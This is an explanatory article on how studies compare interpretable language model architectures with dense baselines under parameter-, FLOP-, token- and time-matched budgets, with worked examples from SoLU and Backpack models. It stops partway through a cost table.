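# Parameter-matched, FLOP-matched and wall-clock comparisons in studies of interpretable language model architectures

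## Interpretable architectures and the budgets a comparison can hold equal

An interpretable architecture is a language model whose designers have constrained its structure or training to make its internal parts easier for people to understand. It usually predicts text somewhat less well than a dense baseline, the ordinary unconstrained model used for comparison, or needs more resources to match it. The size of this difference, called the penalty, depends on whether researchers give both models the same number of parameters, amount of training text, amount of arithmetic or number of hours on a machine. The same two designs can look nearly equal under one of these rules and very different under another.

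### Transformers, loss and superposition

Almost all of these models are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The stream at any depth therefore equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks. Attention modules move information between positions in the text. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. They multiply the stream by a matrix of weights, pass each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiply by a second matrix. The numbers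 between the two matrices are called neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix called the head produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is measured in nats. A model that guessed evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token. Because the loss is averaged over tokens, two models' losses are directly comparable only when both models split text into tokens in the same way.

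To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the passages that activate it. In ordinary models these passages often have nothing obvious in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. On this hypothesis, a model represents many more features (concepts it can detect and use) than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in space instead of its own neuron. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026)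 illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions, which fit but can't each have their own axis. The overlap causes some interference, which is tolerable because only a few features are active on any given input.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a polysemantic network as a compressed version of a larger, sparser one in which every neuron stands for a single concept. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has rigorously proven this superposition hypothesis, but if it is roughly right, it gives a reason to expect a performance penalty in interpretable architectures. A designer who forbids the compression has to build something closer to the larger network or represent fewer features. The penalty should therefore look worst in comparisons that don't allow the interpretable model to grow.

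### The main families

Interpretable architectures change different parts of the transformer. Some change the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the MLP, for instance by using a hard threshold that sets weak signals to exactly zero. Bilinear layers remove that step and multiply two linear projections of the input element by element, so a researcher can analyse the layer from its weights without running text through it. Steerling, a language model from Guide Labs, uses a concept module to express its final hidden state as a sum of labelled and unlabelled concepts before the model predicts the next token.

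Other designs divide the network into many small subnetworks, called experts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that have hundreds of thousands of experts and use only a few for each token, in the hope that each expert will handle one recognisable thing. Designs with sparse activations keep most internal values at zero on any given token, while designs with sparse weights set most of the network's connections to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits, the minimal parts of a network that carry out a task, are roughly 16 times smaller in its weight-sparse models than in dense models of comparable loss. This comparison is loss-matched, meaning that it holds prediction error equal and lets the models differ in interpretability or resources.

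### Counting parameters

For interpretable architectures, the parameter count, N, can mean total, active or nonzero parameters. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores. Active parameters are the weights it uses for one token, which in an expert model may be a small share of the total. The three counts are practically the same in a dense model. In a weight-sparse model, the zeros contribute nothing to behaviour, as *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out, but they still take up memory unless the software stores the matrices in a compressed form.

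Researchers also disagree about which weights to count in N. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, which gives N ≈ 12 × layers × width² for a transformer of standard shape. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) includes them. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the embeddings but includes the head. The choice hardly matters for a very large model, but it can matter a lot for a small one. A model with 4 layers, a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has about 3.1 million weights in its layers and 12.9 million in its embedding table, so including the embeddings makes N about five times larger. This affects comparisons of interpretable architectures because, as Gao and colleagues note, researchers have evaluated most of them only at small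 or moderate scale.

### Counting tokens and operations

Training tokens, D, are the tokens a model processes during training, including repeats. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with D = 1.4 trillion, including 3.4 passes through Wikipedia. A token-matched comparison gives both models the same D, but it does not control for how much arithmetic each model does per token.

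Training compute, C, is that arithmetic, in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

and its derivation takes three steps. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, costs about 2N. The backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and a run has D tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the shortcut against an itemised count for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got ratios between 0.99 and 1.10. For ordinary models in that range, then, the estimate is good to about a tenth. It goes wrong elsewhere.

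Attention is one place where the parameter count N misses compute, because the step in which a model compares each token with others in its context involves no weights. Kaplan and colleagues put the forward compute for this step at 2 × layers × context length × width per token, which is context length / (12 × width) as a fraction of 2N. A model 1,024 wide with a context of 1,024 tokens uses 8% more compute than 2N. At a width of 512 and a context of 8,192 tokens, the omitted step takes a third more compute than everything 2N includes. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which deals with small models, keeps the attention term for this reason.

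Embeddings can also make parameter count a poor guide to compute. An embedding table and an output head with the same number of weights require very different amounts of compute, because the model looks up one row of the table per token but multiplies by the whole head. Kaplan and colleagues left both out of their compute estimate. Porian and colleagues, working with models from 5 million to 901 million parameters, found that ignoring the head undercounts FLOPs by roughly 10% in the larger models and roughly 90% in the smaller ones.

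FLOPs are also harder to count for interpretable architectures, because many of them skip or add computation. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. For a weight-sparse model, N depends on whether one wants nominal or executed FLOPs. Nominal FLOPs include only the operations on nonzero weights, which are all the mathematics requires. Executed FLOPs also include the multiplications by zero that a chip performs when it processes the whole matrix. If one weight in a hundred is nonzero, the two counts for the weight matrices differ by a factor of a hundred, and "training FLOPs" in a paper could refer to either.

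Compute spent outside the language model is easy to overlook. CoCoMix, one of the designs in the survey by Gao and colleagues, trains a language model to predict concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that decomposes hidden states into more readable parts. The 6ND estimate of the language model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the autoencoder.

### Time and inference

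Wall-clock time is the elapsed time of a training run on stated hardware. Two runs with equal FLOPs can take very different times, because chips perform some operations faster than others and because FLOP counts don't include the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory. This is also true of ordinary transformers. Hoffmann and colleagues made their models slightly less deep than earlier work had recommended because the shallower shape ran faster on their machines. A wall-clock-matched comparison therefore tests an architecture together with its software and chips, and its result can change when the software or chips improve.

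Inference, or running the finished model, takes about 2N FLOPs per token, where N is the number of active parameters, plus the attention term. Memory use depends on the total parameter count instead. A mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its weights for each token must normally keep all of them in memory, since the next token may need different ones. Training happens once, but inference continues for as long as people use the model, so a design that takes little compute to train can still need a lot of compute and memory over its lifetime.

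### Scaling laws and compute-optimal training

A comparison at a single budget gives a single gap in loss. To know what the gap is worth, or whether it would shrink in a larger model, researchers use scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to size and data. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the form

L(N, D) = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

which, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes, remains in wide use. L∞ (their paper writes E) is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. The fit of Hoffmann and colleagues, in the more precise digits that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered, has L∞ = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

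The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Gopher's size term is 0.053 nats and its data term is 0.221, for a predicted loss of about 1.97. Chinchilla used about the same compute on a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. Its terms are 0.085 and 0.142, for a predicted loss of about 1.92. Gopher was far too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Chinchilla also beat it on every subset of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts, and needs about a quarter of the FLOPs to run.

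Compute-optimal training chooses the number of parameters N and training tokens D that give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget C. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so the loss is lowest at an intermediate size. An IsoFLOP sweep finds that size directly. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget. The best size grew as C to the power 0.49, so ten times the compute calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the tokens. In practice this became a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

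The five fitted constants are less reliable than the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling*, an attempt to replicate the parametric fit, found significantly different values for L∞ and β. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts behind the original analysis can be interpreted in three ways that differ by up to 15.2%, and that the ratio stays near 20 under all of them. Adding a fixed error to every count distorts the fit more than a proportional error does. When they added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters from every model's count, the kind of error that miscounting embeddings produces, the fitted α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481.

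How FLOPs are counted can change a study's recommendations as well as its fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into larger models. Porian and colleagues reproduced that result on one dataset, with the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.86. The exponent fell to 0.70 when they counted the operations in the model's head, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. Corrections to the training settings lowered it further to 0.52, close to the figure from Hoffmann and colleagues. The FLOP count therefore explains part of the disagreement between the Kaplan and Hoffmann teams.

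The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, and finds that they do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times more training data than Chinchilla's rule prescribes, and correspondingly smaller models. An interpretable model may have its own optimum too. If a study trains it at 20 tokens per parameter because that suits the dense baseline, some of the penalty it reports may come from that choice of ratio. Fitting the formula to each architecture would settle this, but it takes a lot of compute. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) points out that recovering L(N, D) requires near-optimal losses across a broad grid of sizes and token counts, while a curve of best loss against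 compute requires only the lowest losses at each scale. With such a curve for each architecture, a researcher can read off the compute multiplier, the factor by which the interpretable model's training compute must exceed the baseline's to reach the same loss.

### One pair of models under every budget

Models matched on one budget can differ widely on another. Suppose a team trains a dense model and an interpretable model made of many small experts, and matches their training FLOPs, excluding attention.

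| Budget | Dense model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Nonzero parameters | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Active parameters | 1 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 billion | 40 billion |
| Training FLOPs (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Training time on the same machine | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Inference FLOPs per token | 2 billion | 1 billion |

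Suppose also that the two models finish with the same loss. The interpretable model used the same number of training FLOPs as the other model, but it has four times as many total parameters and took twice as many tokens and hours to train. It uses fewer FLOPs at inference. A paper could accurately report any one of these comparisons in its abstract.

Suppose a different team studies the same design at equal total parameters. It shrinks the expert model to 1 billion weights, of which 125 million are active, and still trains on 40 billion tokens. The loss rises, so this team reports a clear penalty where the first team found none, though neither has made a mistake.

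### How the field reports costs

An appendix to the survey by Gao and colleagues lists 35 methods, each with labels for training cost and inference cost and a mark for performance against black-box baselines. The training cost label is "Low" for 11 methods, "Medium" for 18, "High" for 5 and "Very High" for one, weight-sparse training. The table states no matching rule for any entry and gives no parameter count, token count, FLOP budget or training time at which a label holds. The caption defines the performance marks but not the cost labels. Gao and colleagues present the table as a reference for comparing methods, not as a comprehensive evaluation, but the lack of a matching rule makes that comparison hard.

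The labels can't all be on one scale. RoMA, a method that adjusts how a mixture-of-experts model chooses its experts, is rated "None" for inference, which must mean no extra compute over some baseline, since every language model uses some. Generalized additive models, a simple statistical technique from the 1980s, are rated "Low", presumably because they need little compute in absolute terms. Bilinear MLPs are rated "High" for both training and inference, while gated linear units are rated "Low" for both. But a bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the nonlinear function on its gate, and at equal width the two perform almost the same arithmetic. Perhaps "High" refers to the labour of analysing the bilinear weights, though the table doesn't make this clear. Weight-sparse models are rated "Low" for inference, which is right for nominal FLOPs but doubtful for real machines, since the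 survey's text describes them as often inefficient on current hardware.

The performance column has the same problem because it repeats whatever each original paper reported. Fifteen of the 35 methods are marked as having "similar" performance, but some of the underlying studies may have matched parameters and others tokens or compute. A model that equals its baseline with half the FLOPs would get the same mark as one that needs ten times the baseline's FLOPs.

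## How a gap in loss becomes a cost in compute

A study can report the penalty of an interpretable architecture in two ways. It can train the interpretable model and a baseline on the same budget and report the gap in loss, or it can fix the loss and report how much more budget the interpretable model needs to reach it. For the same pair of models, the loss gap is usually a few per cent, while the extra compute can be several times that percentage or even a multiple of the original budget.

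A small gap in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) fitted L ∝ C^(−0.060), where L is loss and C is compute, to an ordinary autoregressive transformer, which predicts text from left to right. At that exponent, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 13%. A constraint that raises loss by 4% therefore cancels most of the gain from doubling the compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that exponents this small are common in language modelling.

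### Deriving the compute multiplier

Suppose the baseline's loss follows k × C^(−a) and the interpretable model's loss follows k′ × C^(−a), with the same exponent a and a larger constant k′. At equal compute the ratio of the two losses is k′/k, whatever C is. Raising the interpretable model's compute by the compute multiplier m brings it level with the baseline:

k′ × (mC)^(−a) = k × C^(−a)

C cancels, which leaves m^a = k′/k, and so

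m = (L_interpretable / L_baseline)^(1/a)

where both losses are the ones at equal compute. With a = 0.060, the power 1/a is about 16.7, which is why small gaps turn into large costs. A loss gap of 1% gives about 1.2 times the compute, 3% gives 1.6 times, 5% gives 2.3 times and 10% gives 4.9 times.

The compute multiplier for a given gap in loss depends on the exponent. Madsen and colleagues report a 90% interval of ±0.002 for theirs, which changes the multiplier for a 10% gap only from about 4.7 to 5.2. Other studies have found somewhat lower exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) extracts values of about 0.048 and 0.052 from earlier work, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates roughly 1/20. With an exponent of 0.05, closing a 10% gap takes 6.7 times the compute.

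The formula also applies to improvements, so it can be tested on a design whose developers measured both the change in loss and the equivalent compute. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) tests a new way for each layer to draw on the outputs of earlier layers, a change unrelated to interpretability. At the largest of four scales, the change lowered loss by 2.7%. Averaged over the four scales, the standard model would have needed 1.58 times the compute to match it. With a = 0.060, the formula also gives 1.58 for a 2.7% reduction. Some of this agreement is luck, since the 2.7% comes from one scale and the study fitted a different kind of curve, but the formula gives the right order of magnitude.

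Papers about improvements usually report the reciprocal of m. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) divide the compute that a standard transformer needs to reach a given loss by the compute that the new design needs, so a value of 1.25 is a saving. An interpretable architecture that needs more compute than the standard transformer would have a value below 1.

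Researchers must also choose which model's loss to compare at. Using the baseline's loss normally means extrapolating the interpretable model's loss curve to find the compute at which it would catch up. It is safer to use the interpretable model's loss and find the compute at which the baseline reached it, because the baseline's measured curve usually passes through that loss already. The two methods agree if the curves have the same shape.

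### The irreducible loss

A pure power law leaves out the irreducible loss L∞, so it can't hold at every scale. With L∞ included, the curve becomes L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−γ). Only the part above L∞ shrinks with compute, and the same algebra gives

m = ((L_interpretable − L∞) / (L_baseline − L∞))^(1/γ)

The exponent γ is larger than a because γ describes only the reducible part of the loss. For a model with the best split between parameters and tokens, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) derives it from the size exponent α and the data exponent β as γ = 1/(1/α + 1/β). The Chinchilla constants of Hoffmann and colleagues give 0.155. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* points out that this figure isn't comparable with exponents for total loss. Using it with total losses would turn a 5% gap into 1.4 times the compute instead of 2.3 times.

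The table below gives the multiplier with no floor and with the Chinchilla constants, for a small baseline with a loss of 3 nats and a baseline with a loss of 1.92 nats, the loss those constants predict for Chinchilla itself.

| Loss gap at equal compute | No floor, a = 0.060 | Floor of 1.69 nats, baseline at 3.00 | Floor of 1.69 nats, baseline at 1.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
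| 3% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 4.9 | 3.8 | about 50 |

The floor makes little difference for the small baseline but a large difference for the large one, where only 0.23 nats of the loss is reducible and a 5% gap adds another 0.10. A constant percentage gap therefore takes more and more extra compute to close as models grow. If the constraint also gave the interpretable model a higher floor, no amount of compute would let it match the baseline once the baseline's loss dropped below that floor.

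The floor is hard to measure. Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1.69 nats and Madsen and colleagues at 1.86 for their autoregressive baseline, while *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* uses 0.72. Different texts and tokenizers account for some of the spread, but the fits are also uncertain.

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, measured how much this uncertainty can affect a multiplier. They modified rotary positional encoding, a common way for transformers to represent how far apart two tokens are, by letting the model learn 32 scaling factors for rotation speeds that designers normally fix by hand. They trained models of five sizes, from 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Any floor between 0.3 and 1.0 nats fitted the baseline's losses with a typical error below 0.006 nats, but the multiplier at the largest size ranged from 0.98 to 1.12 depending on the floor they assumed.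 A multiplier below 1 would mean that the new method wasted compute, which is impossible because its loss was lower than the baseline's at every size.

Karypis and colleagues therefore based their main result on straight lines between the measured points, with loss plotted against the logarithm of compute. This method requires no assumption about the floor, and it gave 1.034. The gaps in their study were only 0.003 to 0.010 nats, and a penalty of several per cent would be easier to distinguish from fitting error. But straight lines avoid the problem only within or near the range of compute a study covered, so projecting a penalty to a much larger model still requires an assumption about the floor.

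### Multipliers at other scales

Even with a known floor, the multiplier stays constant only if the two architectures have the same exponent. If the interpretable model has a smaller exponent γ′, then m grows in proportion to C^(γ/γ′ − 1). An exponent 5% below the baseline's raises m by about 13% for every tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.8 between 10²⁰ and 10²⁵ FLOPs. A small study could easily miss such a difference. Madsen and colleagues' interval for their baseline's exponent already extends about 3% on either side.

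Chen and colleagues say the conventional wisdom is that a new architecture changes the constant in a scaling law but not the exponent. They report several exceptions. In the strongest one, they add layers to the model partway through training. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times the compute to match this design at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 1.8 times at 1.2 × 10²¹. They project 2.7 times at 10²⁵, which is nearly four orders of magnitude beyond their largest run. LeRoPE's multiplier instead fell with model size, from about 1.07 at the smallest size to 1.03 to 1.04 at the largest sizes. Testing only the smallest model would have given a saving about twice that at 2.5 billion parameters.

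Training choices can produce the same kind of drift. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* shows that if researchers keep a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters when the best ratio changes with scale, the exponent for the reducible loss drops to half the smaller of α and β. With the Chinchilla constants, it drops from 0.155 to 0.142. An interpretable model trained this way would seem to fall further behind a baseline trained at the best ratio as scale grows, even if the two architectures scaled equally well. Chen and colleagues guarded against this by fitting a separate training recipe to each architecture they compared.

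Extrapolation is risky even when the training recipes are sound. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared its own fitted scaling law with earlier ones and found similar slopes between roughly 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs but strong disagreement outside that range. A multiplier measured on small runs is evidence about large runs only if it has stayed steady, or changed in a regular way, over several scales.

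### Effective model size

Some studies convert a loss gap into a change in model size instead of compute. If an interpretable model is "equivalent to a model 1.1 times smaller", it has the same loss as an ordinary model with 1/1.1 as many parameters. The corresponding compute multiplier depends on how the researchers trained the ordinary models used for comparison. If those models all saw the same number of tokens, compute is proportional to parameters (C ≈ 6ND), and the multiplier is 1.1. If tokens grew in proportion to parameters, as compute-optimal training roughly requires, the smaller model also trained on 1/1.1 as many tokens, and the multiplier is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. For a model equivalent to one half its size, the multiplier is 2 at fixed tokens and 4 if tokens scale with size.

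### Softmax Linear Units

Anthropic used this measure in 2022, in an early attempt to make large language models more interpretable by changing their architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in the MLP layers. Many transformers used one called GeLU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron separately. The replacement, SoLU, is

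SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns the layer's whole list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest numbers. Large values therefore suppress small ones, so that (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes through almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature with a neuron to itself keeps its strength, and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. This should discourage superposition.

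In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for the larger models. Matching an ordinary model would therefore take about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters. This would require about 1.4 to 2 times as much training compute if the number of tokens is fixed, or 2 to 4 times as much if it grows in proportion to model size.

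Elhage and colleagues then nearly eliminated the penalty by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales a list of numbers to a fixed spread, after the activation function. They trained SoLU models of 1 to 64 layers (about 10 million to 50 billion parameters), each about four times larger than the last, and ordinary models of the same sizes. The SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, which in most cases meant a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats. The 50-billion-parameter SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 1.01 times its size. Seven sets of downstream tests showed no consistent advantage for either design, and training slowed by less than 1%.

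To measure interpretability, several of the authors looked at the passages that most strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two deciding whether a single concept explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the change in architecture raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The gain in interpretability was smaller at the largest size even though the penalty in loss stayed near zero, so an estimate of the extra compute alone would not have shown the decline.

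The LayerNorm also makes the interpretability result harder to believe. It divides by the spread of the activations, so multiplying them all by a constant beforehand doesn't change its output. The softmax denominator only scales the activations by a constant, so LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x × exp(x)). If a feature is spread over many neurons and none is strongly active, SoLU shrinks the activations and the LayerNorm scales them back up. Superposition can therefore survive in activations too weak for a researcher to notice.

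Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that the LayerNorm let some superposition back in. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated passages after the LayerNorm than before it. The test was informal and he knew which passages were which, but the effect was large enough that the team believed it. They called SoLU a "double-edged sword" because it made some features easier to study and may have hidden others. The version with the LayerNorm had no measurable penalty, but it apparently still used some superposition, so its results don't show the penalty for preventing superposition. The version without the LayerNorm gives a better idea of that penalty.

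The team wanted equal performance because, they argued, it would be hard to persuade companies to spend millions of dollars more on a model that was no better, even if it was dramatically more interpretable. This is an argument about cost at equal loss. *interpretability isn't free*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that demanding the same loss means expecting interpretability without giving anything up. The result without the LayerNorm supports that objection, but it doesn't reduce the commercial problem.

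SoLU is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic later added a note to the paper saying that the team had become more pessimistic about its interpretability measure, because the strongest activations reveal little about the weaker ones. Then, in October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues rejected the wider approach of building models without superposition as "more fundamentally non-viable" in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

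Bricken and colleagues used a small example to show why training on cross-entropy loss can favour a less interpretable neuron. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and the text contains four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it responds to two, it is harder to interpret, but the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. They instead applied sparse autoencoders to models after training. Their argument counts against trying to make every neuron stand for one concept, but it applies less to weight-sparse models and concept modules, which constrain other parts of the network.

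### Why benchmark percentages don't convert

Many papers report the penalty in benchmark scores instead of loss. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of comparable open models. The exponent of 0.060 in the formula for m describes loss, and benchmark scores follow different curves, so the factor of 4.9 that the formula gives for 10% is not a valid estimate of the compute the model wastes.

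A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, and on many tests guessing sets a lower limit, such as 25% when each question has four options. On such a test, a model that scores 54% against a baseline's 60% has "90% of the capability" by the usual arithmetic, but only 83% of the baseline's improvement over guessing. How much compute the six-point gap represents depends on how fast the baseline's score rises with compute. The gap corresponds to about a 3.2-fold difference in compute if the baseline gains 12 points for every tenfold increase, and a 100-fold difference if it gains 3.

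*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* illustrates the problem. Its standard 28-billion-parameter model averaged 44.6 on twelve benchmarks and its modified model averaged 52.4, so the standard model scored 85% as high. On individual tests, this ratio ranged from 76% on MATH (competition problems) to 91% on ARC-C (school science questions), even though the difference in compute between the two models is the same for every test. Putting the average ratio into the loss formula would give a multiplier of about 15, far above the 1.58 that the study found from its loss curves.

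A proper conversion needs a scaling curve for the benchmark, which can be derived from the loss or fitted directly. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) fits one law for loss against compute and another for average error against loss, and finds that the error falls exponentially as the loss improves. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations* fits scores directly, on tests where the model writes out its answers. Even on a single test, the fitted constants can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. With either curve, a researcher can estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match the interpretable model's score.

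The curve must also come from models trained on similar data with similar methods. Chen and colleagues report that their 7.4-billion-parameter model matches the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, from 2020, on the CORE benchmark suite while using about 20 times less compute. The advantage was 1.8 times when they compared loss against their own standard transformer at the same budget. Most of the factor of 20 presumably comes from better data and training methods, and a benchmark comparison with an older or differently trained model can't separate their effect from the architecture's.

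## Equal parameter counts

The simplest way to compare two architectures on equal terms is to give them the same number of parameters. You can calculate the count from the shapes of a model's weight matrices without running the model, and it doesn't change with the chip, the batch size or the length of the text. The memory needed to store the weights is also proportional to the count. At two bytes per weight, 170 million parameters take up 340 megabytes. Training needs several times more memory because the usual optimisers store extra numbers for every weight, but that also grows in proportion to the count. Matching parameters is an old custom too. Scaling laws use parameter count as an input, and Elhage and colleagues described a SoLU model as equal to an ordinary model of a different size.

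The objection to matching parameter counts is that they leave out how often the model uses each parameter. A token uses every weight in an ordinary MLP once, but only one row of the input embedding table. A model that sends each token through the same layer four times uses that layer's weights four times. In mixture-of-experts and weight-sparse models, the comparison also depends on whether the count is of total, active or nonzero parameters.

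Dividing a model's forward FLOPs per token by its parameter count gives a quick check of whether matching parameters also matches compute. The ratio is about 2 for an ordinary transformer. Matching parameters therefore roughly matches compute if an interpretable architecture's ratio is also near 2, but if its ratio is 20, the interpretable model gets ten times the compute, and the parameter counts don't show the difference. Backpack language models and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks get opposite results on this check.

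### How a Backpack makes predictions

In an ordinary transformer, the final hidden state is a nonlinear function of the whole text so far, so a change to the way the model represents one word has effects that are hard to predict. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, proposed a design that restricts this. A Backpack gives every token in the vocabulary a set of sense vectors, 16 in most of their experiments, which stay the same in every context. The representation from which the model predicts the next token is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

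o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij × C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is the ℓ-th sense of the token at position j, and α_ℓij is a non-negative weight for how much that sense matters at position i. A standard transformer computes these weights from the text.

The output head then only multiplies o_i by a matrix, so each word's score is a sum over senses. Each sense vector adds a fixed amount, scaled by α, to the score of each word. A researcher can therefore multiply a sense vector by the output matrix to see which words it promotes, and these words are the same in every context. For the word "science", one sense promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and a third "settled".

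This also makes edits predictable. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many words for professions, such as "nurse" and "CEO", carried a gender stereotype. They measured bias by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so 1 means no bias. Removing sense 10 from the profession words lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. A similar edit to the word embeddings of an ordinary transformer lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

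A Backpack can be interpreted only as far as the weights α, which set how much each sense counts in a given context. An opaque transformer computes these weights, and it holds nearly three quarters of the model's parameters. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable and that they believe no architecture is.

### Counting a Backpack's penalty

The abstract of "Backpack Language Models" reports that a 170-million-parameter Backpack matches the loss of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million parameters. Hewitt and colleagues trained their own baseline at GPT-2 small's size instead of using the model OpenAI released. Both models saw 52 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, with the same tokenizer and a context of 512 tokens. On held-out text, the Backpack had a perplexity of 20.1 and the transformer 20.2. Perplexity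 is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two losses differ by about 0.005 nats. These results support the claimed match, though the team trained only one model of each kind at this size and did no tuning.

The layer sizes in the paper's appendix show where the other 46 million parameters come from. Storing 16 vectors for each of 50,257 tokens would take an enormous table, so the Backpack computes them from the token's embedding, which has width d = 768, with a small feed-forward network. The first half of the network widens the embedding to 4d and narrows it back to d, which takes 8d² weights. The second half widens it to 4d and then to 16d, which takes 4d² + 64d². The two halves have 76d² weights, or 44.8 million. The last step in computing α takes another 2d², or 1.2 million, for a total of 46.0 million.

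The FLOPs per token follow from the same layer sizes. The baseline uses 256.5 million: 169.9 million for its layers' weights, 77.2 million for the output head and 9.4 million for attention. The Backpack uses all of these plus 89.7 million for the sense network and 9.0 million to weight and sum the senses, for a total of 355.2 million.

| What is counted | Transformer | Backpack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
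| Parameters in the transformer core | 124 million | 124 million | 1.00 |
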